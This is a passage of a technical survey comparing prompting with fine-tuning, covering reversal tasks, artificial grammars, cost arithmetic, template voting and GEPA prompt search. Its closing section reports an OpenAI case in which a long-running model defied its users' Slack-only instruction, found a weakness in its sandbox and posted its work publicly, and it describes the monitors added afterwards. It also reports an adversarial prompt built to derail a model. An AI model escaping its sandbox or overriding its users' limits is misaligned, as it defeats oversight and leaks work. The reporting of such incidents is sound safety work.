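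The type of training also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, whose pretraining includes filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which only predicts the next token. Changing the fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved performance on reversal tasks by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping the words within names and similar phrases in their normal order. They argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens, and a rare fact may appear in only one direction.

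### Invented facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods on this kind of data. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, then scored it by which of several possible answers it found most probable. Besides the invented celebrities, they wrote three new datasets out of nonsense words:

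- A hundred comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp".
- Sixty-nine syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The right conclusion, "All troff are yomp", was one of six options.
- A hierarchy of 110 categories, based on real animals and objects but with every noun, verb and adjective replaced. If dogs become "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony", a model that reads that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony should conclude that gruds are rony.

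The hierarchy was described in 2,200 short articles and allowed several tests. In the hardest test, the articles stated only which larger category a given category belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else about it.

| Test | Documents in the prompt | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Nearly perfect | Near zero | About as good as prompting |
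| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Somewhat better than plain fine-tuning | Weakest of the three | Best |
| Nonsense syllogisms | Much better than plain fine-tuning | Above chance | Best overall |
| Hierarchy, reversals and syllogisms | Better than plain fine-tuning | Above chance on reversals | Often better than prompting |
| Hierarchy, held-out categories | Hardly better than plain fine-tuning | Poor | Still poor |

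The near-zero score on the celebrities is worse than chance, since random guessing among four names would get about 25%. The training data also described a second group of celebrities, whose names came before the description in some sentences and after it in others. The fine-tuned model always chose a name from this second group, whatever the description was, because it had learned which names can end a sentence but not which name belonged to which film.

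Plain fine-tuning did better on reversals in the hierarchy, where the model could infer the answer from other facts. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may never have seen "eagles are a type of bird", but if it has also learned that eagles have wings, it can use that fact to connect eagles with birds. The reversal curse is therefore likely to be worst for isolated facts, such as a new employee's job title.

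Prompting may have done poorly on held-out categories partly because the prompt left out the relevant articles. On the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model did worse with longer prompts. If the hierarchy was one of these datasets and only one article contained the fact about a category, the prompt would have left that article out seven times in eight. Missing articles can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning used all of them and also did badly.

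Prompting's advantage also depends on the model and the words in the documents. On some tests, including syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the documents in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning. When Lampinen and colleagues gave the celebrities nonsense names, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much worse with the documents in its prompt. They tested only Gemini models.

### Training on the model's own inferences

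If a model can draw a conclusion from a document in its prompt, it can write the conclusion down, and a developer can add it to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways:

1. They gave the model one sentence at a time and asked for rephrasings and reversals. From "femp are more dangerous than glon", it could write "glon are less dangerous than femp".
2. They gave it all the documents, picked one of them, and asked what followed from that document in combination with the others.

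They then fine-tuned the model on the original documents and the new sentences together. The documents already implied everything in the new sentences, but training now covers the direction being tested. This is why fine-tuning could match prompting on the celebrity test and beat it on several others. Adding the new sentences also helped the smaller Flash-8B.

Splitting the enlarged documents into separate sentences improved the results further. If a rephrasing comes right after the original sentence, the model can predict it from the original, so training on it changes the weights very little. The model learns more from the rephrasing when it appears on its own.

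The method lets a developer use a long prompt once, during training, instead of including it in every query. Its success doesn't show that fine-tuning learns better than prompting from the same data, because the method uses extra computation and relies on prompting to produce its training data. The inferences need checking because fine-tuning would also teach the model any false ones.

### Learning a grammar from examples

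Ghosh and colleagues tested a very different kind of learning. They used artificial languages whose strings follow a fixed set of rules. In one language, three of the building blocks are:

- Block X is "3 1" or "1 2 3".
- Block Y is "6 5" or "6 4 5".
- Block Z is "9 8 7" or "8 7".

A larger block might consist of Y, X and Z in that order, as in "6 5 3 1 9 8 7", and whole strings combine several larger blocks. The models were given no rules or instructions, only between 1 and 1,024 example strings, either as training data or in the prompt.

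The test compared unseen grammatical strings with strings that a single edit had made ungrammatical. The score is the AUROC, here the chance that a random grammatical string has a lower loss than a random ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers tested 18 open base models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. They used the best number of epochs for fine-tuning and the best number of repetitions of the examples for prompting.

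| Model family | Fine-tuning, average over 1 to 1,024 examples | Prompting, up to 32 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| OPT | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The table shows that the choice of model matters much more for prompting than for fine-tuning. After enough fine-tuning, every model scored above 0.99, whatever its size. With prompting, the newer Llama 3 family did worst, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model beat its 12-billion-parameter one. The table can't show which method is better, because its two columns cover different numbers of examples.

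Given the same number of examples, fine-tuning did better than prompting in most models, and its lead grew with the number of examples. Prompting came close in Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B.

Ghosh and colleagues then changed between one and five rules and tested the models on the new languages without further examples. The first change turned "1 2 3" into "1 3 2". Prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well, and both gave good results only on the language with a single change. This tie is weak evidence that the methods generalise equally well, because the examples contained no information about which rules would change. A model that had learned the original language perfectly would have good reason to find "1 3 2" improbable. On MNLI, which tested the models on new genres of text, fine-tuning did better on both familiar and unfamiliar genres. Ghosh and colleagues give this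 result less weight because some models may have trained on MNLI, but the test is closer to what most users do.

Prompting was also more sensitive than fine-tuning to the symbols in the strings. In Qwen 2.5 7B, replacing the digits with letters, or with tokens that are very rare in pretraining data, changed the prompting results considerably even though the grammar was the same. The rare tokens gave the worst results. Fine-tuning results varied much less. Similarly, nonsense names hurt prompting in Lampinen and colleagues' tests. Prompting alone may therefore be unreliable for a company whose data are full of internal product codes.

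The study tested only fine-tuning that changes all the weights, and only base models with up to 13 billion parameters, so it can't show whether its findings hold for today's largest models.

### Why the two studies can both be right

The studies test different abilities. To reverse a fact or complete a syllogism, a model needs the relevant sentences and some skill in reasoning, which Gemini 1.5 Flash already had. Putting the sentences in the prompt lets it apply that skill directly, while fine-tuning on them mostly makes those sentences more probable. An artificial grammar offers little to reason about and nothing familiar to recognise, so the model has to estimate which symbols follow which. Fine-tuning can go over the same strings dozens of times to do this, but repeating the examples in the prompt made the results worse.

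The studies also used different models. Gemini 1.5 Flash is an instruction-tuned model built for long prompts, while many of the open models were small or had short context windows. Flash-8B's weaker results suggest that the choice of model explains part of the disagreement.

In a side experiment with features of both studies, Lampinen and colleagues invented an operation on mathematical expressions that resembles taking a derivative. For example, it turns $b^x$ into $x^b$. The model saw worked examples and had to apply the operation to new combinations of expressions. Prompting worked better with few examples, but adding more steadily improved fine-tuning and hardly changed the prompting results. Bertsch and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning sometimes overtook long prompts when it had more data.

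A developer who wants a model to answer questions about new policies should usually start by putting the policies in the prompt. A developer has good reason to fine-tune if the task is to sort documents by a house style and there are thousands of labelled examples that resemble the documents the model will later sort.

### Where specialised models still win

A language model may be the wrong choice for some kinds of data, whether prompted or fine-tuned. Rezaee reviewed 186 papers on structured data such as tables, graphs and time series. Language models were competitive on tables when labels were extremely scarce, because column names like "age" and "income" let them draw on their pretraining. With more labels, gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, performed better at a much lower cost.

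Even some of the language models' wins on tabular data are doubtful. Tabula-8B reportedly beat boosted trees by 5 to 15 points, but later work found test data in its training set. It also found that the same base model, instruction-tuned without any tables, reached 92% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy.

The order in which someone lists the connections in a graph, such as a network of friendships, shouldn't matter. A graph neural network is designed to give the same answer in any order. A language model reads the connections as a sequence of tokens, so its answer may change with the order. Rezaee cites an experiment in which Fatemi and colleagues changed only how they wrote the graph as text. Accuracy changed by 5 to 62 points, depending on the task.

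Tan and colleagues removed or replaced the language model in three time-series forecasting systems built around one. The simpler versions did as well or better in most comparisons on 13 datasets, and some needed as little as a thousandth of the time to train and run. These systems involved training, so the result is evidence against using a language model for forecasting, not against prompting in particular. Rezaee worked alone in selecting the papers and didn't combine their results statistically, but the individual experiments are persuasive. For predicting customer departures from a table of 50,000 past accounts, boosted trees are a better first choice than either a prompt or a fine-tuned language model.

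### When fine-tuning pays for itself

A prompt's demonstrations cost money with every query, while fine-tuning costs money once. Let $F$ be the price of fine-tuning, $n$ the number of demonstrations, $t$ their average length in tokens and $c$ the price per token. If the fine-tuned model needs no demonstrations and otherwise costs the same to run, it pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{F}{n \times t \times c}$$

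queries. As an illustration, take 500 demonstrations of 100 tokens each at $2 per million tokens. They add 50,000 tokens, or $0.10, to each query, so a $50 fine-tune pays for itself after 500 queries.

That number depends heavily on the set-up. The second row of the table assumes that the provider saves its computation for the fixed part of the prompt and charges a tenth of the usual price to reuse it. The last row adds the cost of generating inferences for training. If the model rereads all 500 examples for each example, it processes 25 million tokens, which costs another $50, not counting its output.

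| Set-up | Demonstration cost per query | Queries until fine-tuning is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 500 fixed demonstrations | $0.10 | 500 |
| The same, with saved computation | $0.01 | 5,000 |
| 20 demonstrations chosen for each query | $0.004 | 12,500 |
| 500 fixed demonstrations, compared with fine-tuning on added inferences | $0.10 | 1,000 |

Reported reductions in computation need as much scrutiny as reported accuracy. Liu and colleagues estimated that their fine-tuned T0 needed over 1,000 times less computation per query than prompted GPT-3, and that training it took about as much computation as 20 GPT-3 queries. Leaving out the demonstrations accounted for a factor of about 40, and using a smaller model with a different architecture accounted for the remaining factor of about 32. Processing the demonstrations once and reusing the stored results would have removed nearly all of the first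 factor, though for GPT-3 that could mean storing up to 144 gigabytes for a single long prompt.

The calculation leaves out staff time and any extra charge for hosting a custom model. It also assumes the task stays the same. If the rules change every month and the developer has to fine-tune again each time, a service with 400 queries a month never recovers the $50, even at the full price of $0.10 per query.

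## Can better prompts replace training when consistency is the goal?

A developer who can't retrain a model every month, or can't change its weights at all, has to get consistent answers by prompting. Combining the answers from several prompts makes a model's answers more consistent, and software can now write prompts that raise accuracy more than some forms of training do. But none of the methods compared here, whether it changes the prompt or the weights, completely stops a prompt's wording from affecting the results.

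### Voting across templates

One simple remedy is to put the same question into several templates and take the most common answer. (Self-consistency samples a single prompt repeatedly, so it can't cancel an error that the prompt itself causes.) Suppose that each of five templates gives a wrong answer 20% of the time and that the errors are independent. The majority is wrong if at least three of the five answers are wrong, which has a probability of

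$$\binom{5}{3} 0.2^3 \cdot 0.8^2 + \binom{5}{4} 0.2^4 \cdot 0.8 + 0.2^5 \approx 0.058$$

The vote has cut the error rate from 20% to about 6%. But all five answers come from the same model, and if it doesn't know a fact, a new template won't supply it. The gain shrinks as more of the errors are shared:

| Errors | One template | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 20% | 6% |
| Half on questions that every template gets wrong | 20% | 11% |
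| All on questions that every template gets wrong | 20% | 20% |

Taking a majority vote across prompt templates can make answers to hard questions more consistent but less accurate. If 60% of templates give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, a vote of five templates chosen at random is wrong about 68% of the time.

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested voting with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten classification and multiple-choice tasks. They changed only the formatting, such as capitals and spacing, and measured the gap between the best and worst formats. The table gives averages over the tasks, with two small models for comparison.

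| Model | Method | Accuracy | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | One template | 60.5% | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One template | 56.3% | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | One template | 74.1% | 4.5 |
| | Vote | 74.2% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | One template | 62.4% | 3.2 |
| | Vote | 62.5% | 1.8 |

Voting reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The reduction matters most for the tasks where even these models had a spread of 8 to 10 points. But accuracy hardly changed. If GPT-4.1's errors had been independent across formats, five votes would have raised its accuracy from 62% to about 72%, so its errors must have been mostly the same from one format to the next. Voting therefore improves consistency, but it requires running the model several times for every question.

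### Remedies for small models

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several remedies on eight open models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights and 52 tasks. Batch calibration, which corrects a model's bias towards certain labels, reduced the spread significantly on six of the eight models. It also raised accuracy, but did badly when some labels were much more common than others.

Averaging the label probabilities from several templates reduced the spread on four models but also lowered accuracy. One bad template can make the average wrong even when most templates are right. If three templates give the right answer to a yes-or-no question probabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.05, the average is 0.42 and the system answers wrongly. A majority vote would pick the right answer.

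Light fine-tuning on differently formatted prompts raised accuracy but significantly reduced the spread on only one model. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. So the best remedy for these models changed neither the weights nor the wording of the prompt. It needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide, whereas voting needs only the model's answers.

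The scoring method also affects how sensitive a model appears. Seleznyov and colleagues found less sensitivity when they ranked the permitted answers by probability than when the model wrote its answer. Hua and colleagues found the opposite when a language-model judge marked the written answers. A remedy that appears to reduce sensitivity under one scoring method therefore needs testing under the other.

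### Searching for a prompt automatically

Voting accepts that templates differ, while prompt optimisation looks for a better one. Software proposes a prompt, scores it on examples, keeps it if it does well, and revises it. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) have a language model do the revising:

1. Start with a short prompt and divide the examples into a feedback set and a selection set.
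2. Pick one of the prompts kept so far and run it on a few feedback examples.
3. Show a language model the prompt, the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, and ask for a better prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few examples. If it scores higher than the old one, keep it and score it on the whole selection set.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

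In step 2, GEPA picks among prompts that are the best on at least one selection example, because the search tends to get stuck if it always revises the current best prompt. A prompt with a mediocre average can still be picked if it solves a question that no other prompt solves. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule raised scores by 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

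The resulting prompts are mostly detailed instructions. In a system that answers HotpotQA questions, the starting prompt for one step just told the model to produce a search query from the question and a summary of what it had found. The optimised version for GPT-4.1 Mini told it to search for the missing facts and not to rephrase the original question.

Agrawal and colleagues compared this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights to make the better-scoring attempts at a task more likely. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B:

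| Task | Starting prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (two-step questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (exam mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
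| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat reinforcement learning on five of the six tasks, but most of its lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. Both tasks require a system to look things up over several steps, so a clear explanation of each step should help a lot. GEPA's lead on LiveBench-Math is under a point, and it trailed by about two problems out of thirty on AIME.

GEPA's revising model also received written feedback on why an attempt had failed, while GRPO received only a score. Although using such feedback is an advantage of working in language, the experiment doesn't compare prompts and weights on equal terms. GRPO gained just one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 attempts, so a better-tuned run might have narrowed the gap.

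The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer attempts than reinforcement learning comes from IFBench, where the search reached its best prompt after 678 attempts. But the full budget for that task was 3,593 attempts, and nobody could know after 678 that the search had already found its best prompt. Averaged over all six tasks, GEPA's budget was about a sixth of reinforcement learning's, which is still a large reduction.

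### Does the winning prompt work elsewhere?

Picking the highest-scoring of many prompts favours lucky ones. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70% and the developer scores each on 100 examples. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points, and if the scores are independent, the highest will average about 79%. In use, that prompt will still be right 70% of the time. Developers score real prompts on the same examples, so the scores tend to rise and fall together and the inflation is usually smaller.

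Agrawal and colleagues report that scores for GEPA's instructions dropped less between the selection set and the test set than earlier work had found for optimised instructions. In their results, however, a variant that merges parts of different prompts scored 28.2 on IFBench with Qwen3 8B, well below the starting prompt's 36.9. The starting prompt was also in the pool, so the merged prompt should have scored at least as high on the selection set. Either the merged prompt had overfitted to the selection examples or those examples were a poor guide to the test. A developer can catch this by keeping a third set of examples out of the search and running both the old and new prompts on it.

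Prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points when reused unchanged, compared with 12.2 points for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. About half of the transferred gain came from HotpotQA. The gain was only 1 to 3 points on IFBench and the two mathematics tasks.

An instruction to look for the missing fact is good advice for any model, so it can carry over even though Sclar and colleagues found that good formats often don't. The benefit of a formatting detail, such as where a colon goes, depends on the quirks of a particular model. Agrawal and colleagues tested transfer in only one direction between one pair of models, so it is still worth repeating the search, or at least the test, after switching models.

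GEPA optimises average accuracy and doesn't measure consistency at all, so differences in users' own wording can still change the answers.

### Training on many wordings

The obvious way to prepare a model for varied wording is to include it in training. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, fine-tuned four base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from task types not used in training. Each dataset had several prompt templates. They scored answers by Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 1.

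Training on several templates per dataset instead of one helped the smallest models most. When the template changed between training batches but not within them, Llama 3.2 1B's score with its worst test template rose from 0.210 to 0.363, and Qwen3 0.6B's rose from 0.308 to 0.449. But the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of the average score.

Researchers have also tried to train for consistency directly. A consistency loss adds a penalty for giving different predictions to two wordings of the same question:

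$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \text{JS}(p_1, p_2)$$

Here $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual training loss, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predictions for the two wordings, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is zero if the predictions are identical and 0.69 if they do not overlap. If the probability of "yes" is 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under the other, the divergence is about 0.06.

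A contrastive loss instead acts on the hidden states, pulling together those for different wordings of the same question and pushing apart those for different questions phrased the same way.

Neither loss reliably beat simply training on many templates. In the Llama models, the consistency loss produced the most similar predictions across templates on the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. Seleznyov and colleagues also found that adding a consistency loss to their light fine-tuning increased the spread and lowered accuracy on every model.

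The contrastive loss had a different fault. Sadrieh and Štefánik had applied it at the end of the correct answer, as its inventors did, and the hidden states there grouped by meaning. But the grouping was weak at the end of the prompt, where the model has to start answering. In a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) moved the loss to the end of the prompt. The grouping there became much stronger in both small models, but consistency didn't improve, and Qwen3 0.6B's score fell by 4.4 points. Similar hidden states for similar questions may therefore be a by-product of a good model rather than a cause of consistency.

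### When wordings pull the weights in opposite directions

Sadrieh argues that the gap between the best and worst templates misses most of the problem, because the best template differs from question to question. Suppose template A gets question 1 right and question 2 wrong, and template B does the reverse. Both score 50%, so the gap between the templates is zero, although every answer depends on the template. The thesis measures this by

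$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap between the best and worst template overall}}{\text{average gap between the best and worst template on each question}}$$

which is 1 in this example. It would be 0 if the same template were best on every question and another were worst on every question. The average was 54% over the four models and 11 test datasets. It was about 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates were bad for nearly every question, and over 70% on WiC and a set of hard inference questions. A model that is half guessing will also give answers that vary with the template in no particular pattern, so some of the variation on hard tasks may be guesswork.

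Choosing a better template can't remove inconsistency if it comes from combinations of template and question. Sadrieh therefore studied training a model on all the wordings of a question at once. Each wording produces a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to change each weight. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings gave different directions for 57% of the weights, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size.

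The 57% sounds worse than it is. With five wordings and directions chosen by coin toss, at least two would disagree for 94% of the weights, so the wordings agree much more than chance would predict. Still, the cancelled part might be what the model needs in order to handle all the wordings, and Sadrieh adapted two methods for merging separately trained models to recover it. One of them, Prompt-TIES, works like this:

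1. For each wording, set the smallest 20% of the numbers in its gradient to zero.
2. For each weight, add up what is left and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the numbers with that sign.

If four wordings give one weight the values 0.8, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, and step 1 removes the 0.1, the remaining values have a positive sum. The method therefore averages only the positive ones, 0.8 and 0.5, and gets 0.65. A plain average of all four would be 0.275. The other method, Prompt-DARE, drops values at random in step 1 and scales up the rest.

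On the two small models, the methods roughly halved the variance of a question's scores across templates. However, the measure excludes questions that the model gets wrong with every template, so the average variance also falls when training turns an unstable answer into one that is always wrong. The thesis includes an example of such a question, and accuracy fell somewhat in Llama 3.2 1B, though not in Qwen3 0.6B.

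The gap between the best and worst templates barely changed. The advantage also disappeared in the two models with 8 billion weights, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA to save computation. Sadrieh suggests that LoRA's added weights don't line up in a way that allows merging them number by number. It will remain unclear whether model size or LoRA caused the loss until someone trains a larger model in full with these methods.

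For now, the most useful training advice is to include more prompt templates. In the thesis, adding templates generally helped, and the first few additions helped most. Attempts to pick one ideal training template failed, and the two small models shared the same best template on only about 30% of the datasets.

### Can a few examples replace instruction tuning?

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin and colleagues tested whether a prompt could do the job of instruction tuning. They introduced URIAL, a fixed prompt with a few carefully styled examples of good replies. The version with three examples is about 1,000 tokens long. The base model Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with a URIAL prompt, compared with 4.44 for its developer's instruction-tuned version. The tuned model also wrongly denied that Facebook had changed its name, which Lin and colleagues took as a sign that tuning can make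 a model forget things.

URIAL's developers concluded that tuning may matter less than previously believed if the base model is strong. But URIAL's win over one tuned model could equally be due to poor tuning. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) found that URIAL still did worse than instruction tuning on MT-Bench, a test of conversations with follow-up questions, especially when the base model was more capable. Adding more high-quality examples to the prompt narrowed the gap but did not close it.

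Neither result is much evidence about consistency. Sadrieh and Štefánik's experiment is more useful because it compares prompting with four demonstrations to fine-tuning across many templates. For three of the four base models, prompting did worse than even ordinary fine-tuning on one template per dataset. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 0.051 without demonstrations, 0.192 with four and 0.479 after fine-tuning.

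Qwen3 8B was the exception. With four demonstrations it averaged 0.660, better than the 0.634 from fine-tuning on one template and close to the best result from fine-tuning on many templates, 0.673. With its worst template it scored 0.469, compared with 0.477 to 0.485 after fine-tuning on many templates. These differences are small enough that a developer might well prefer the prompt. However, this "base" model could already use the format of a chat assistant before fine-tuning, so it had probably seen similar material in pretraining, and the prompt may have drawn on what was in effect earlier instruction tuning.

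### An instruction is no guarantee

Instruction-tuned models don't always follow instructions. IFBench tests whether their replies meet precise requirements that a program can check. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 47.8% with the starting prompt, 52.7% with GEPA's prompt, and 56.0% with the GEPA variant that merges prompts. The model dates from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but even small failure rates add up when a prompt contains many rules.

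Extra text can make a model misread an instruction that it would otherwise follow. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for harmless-looking additions that lower a model's score. The resulting prompt mixed the formatting instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's replies ended with the literal words "final answer" in angle brackets instead of the number. The model may have solved many of the problems, but a program that reads only the last line would not have found the answers.

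Instructions can also conflict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that was trying to improve on a public benchmark for training small language models. Its users had told it to post results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to post them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, then posted its work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

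Earlier models failed to post to GitHub only because they gave up when the sandbox blocked them. They may have followed the wrong instruction just as readily. If so, the mistake had been harmless until the new model persisted and caused a leak. A prompt that explicitly told the model to ignore the benchmark's request might have prevented this, but someone would have had to anticipate the conflict.

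OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember helped. In addition to this training, it paused access to the model, then built tests from the failures it had seen and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out.
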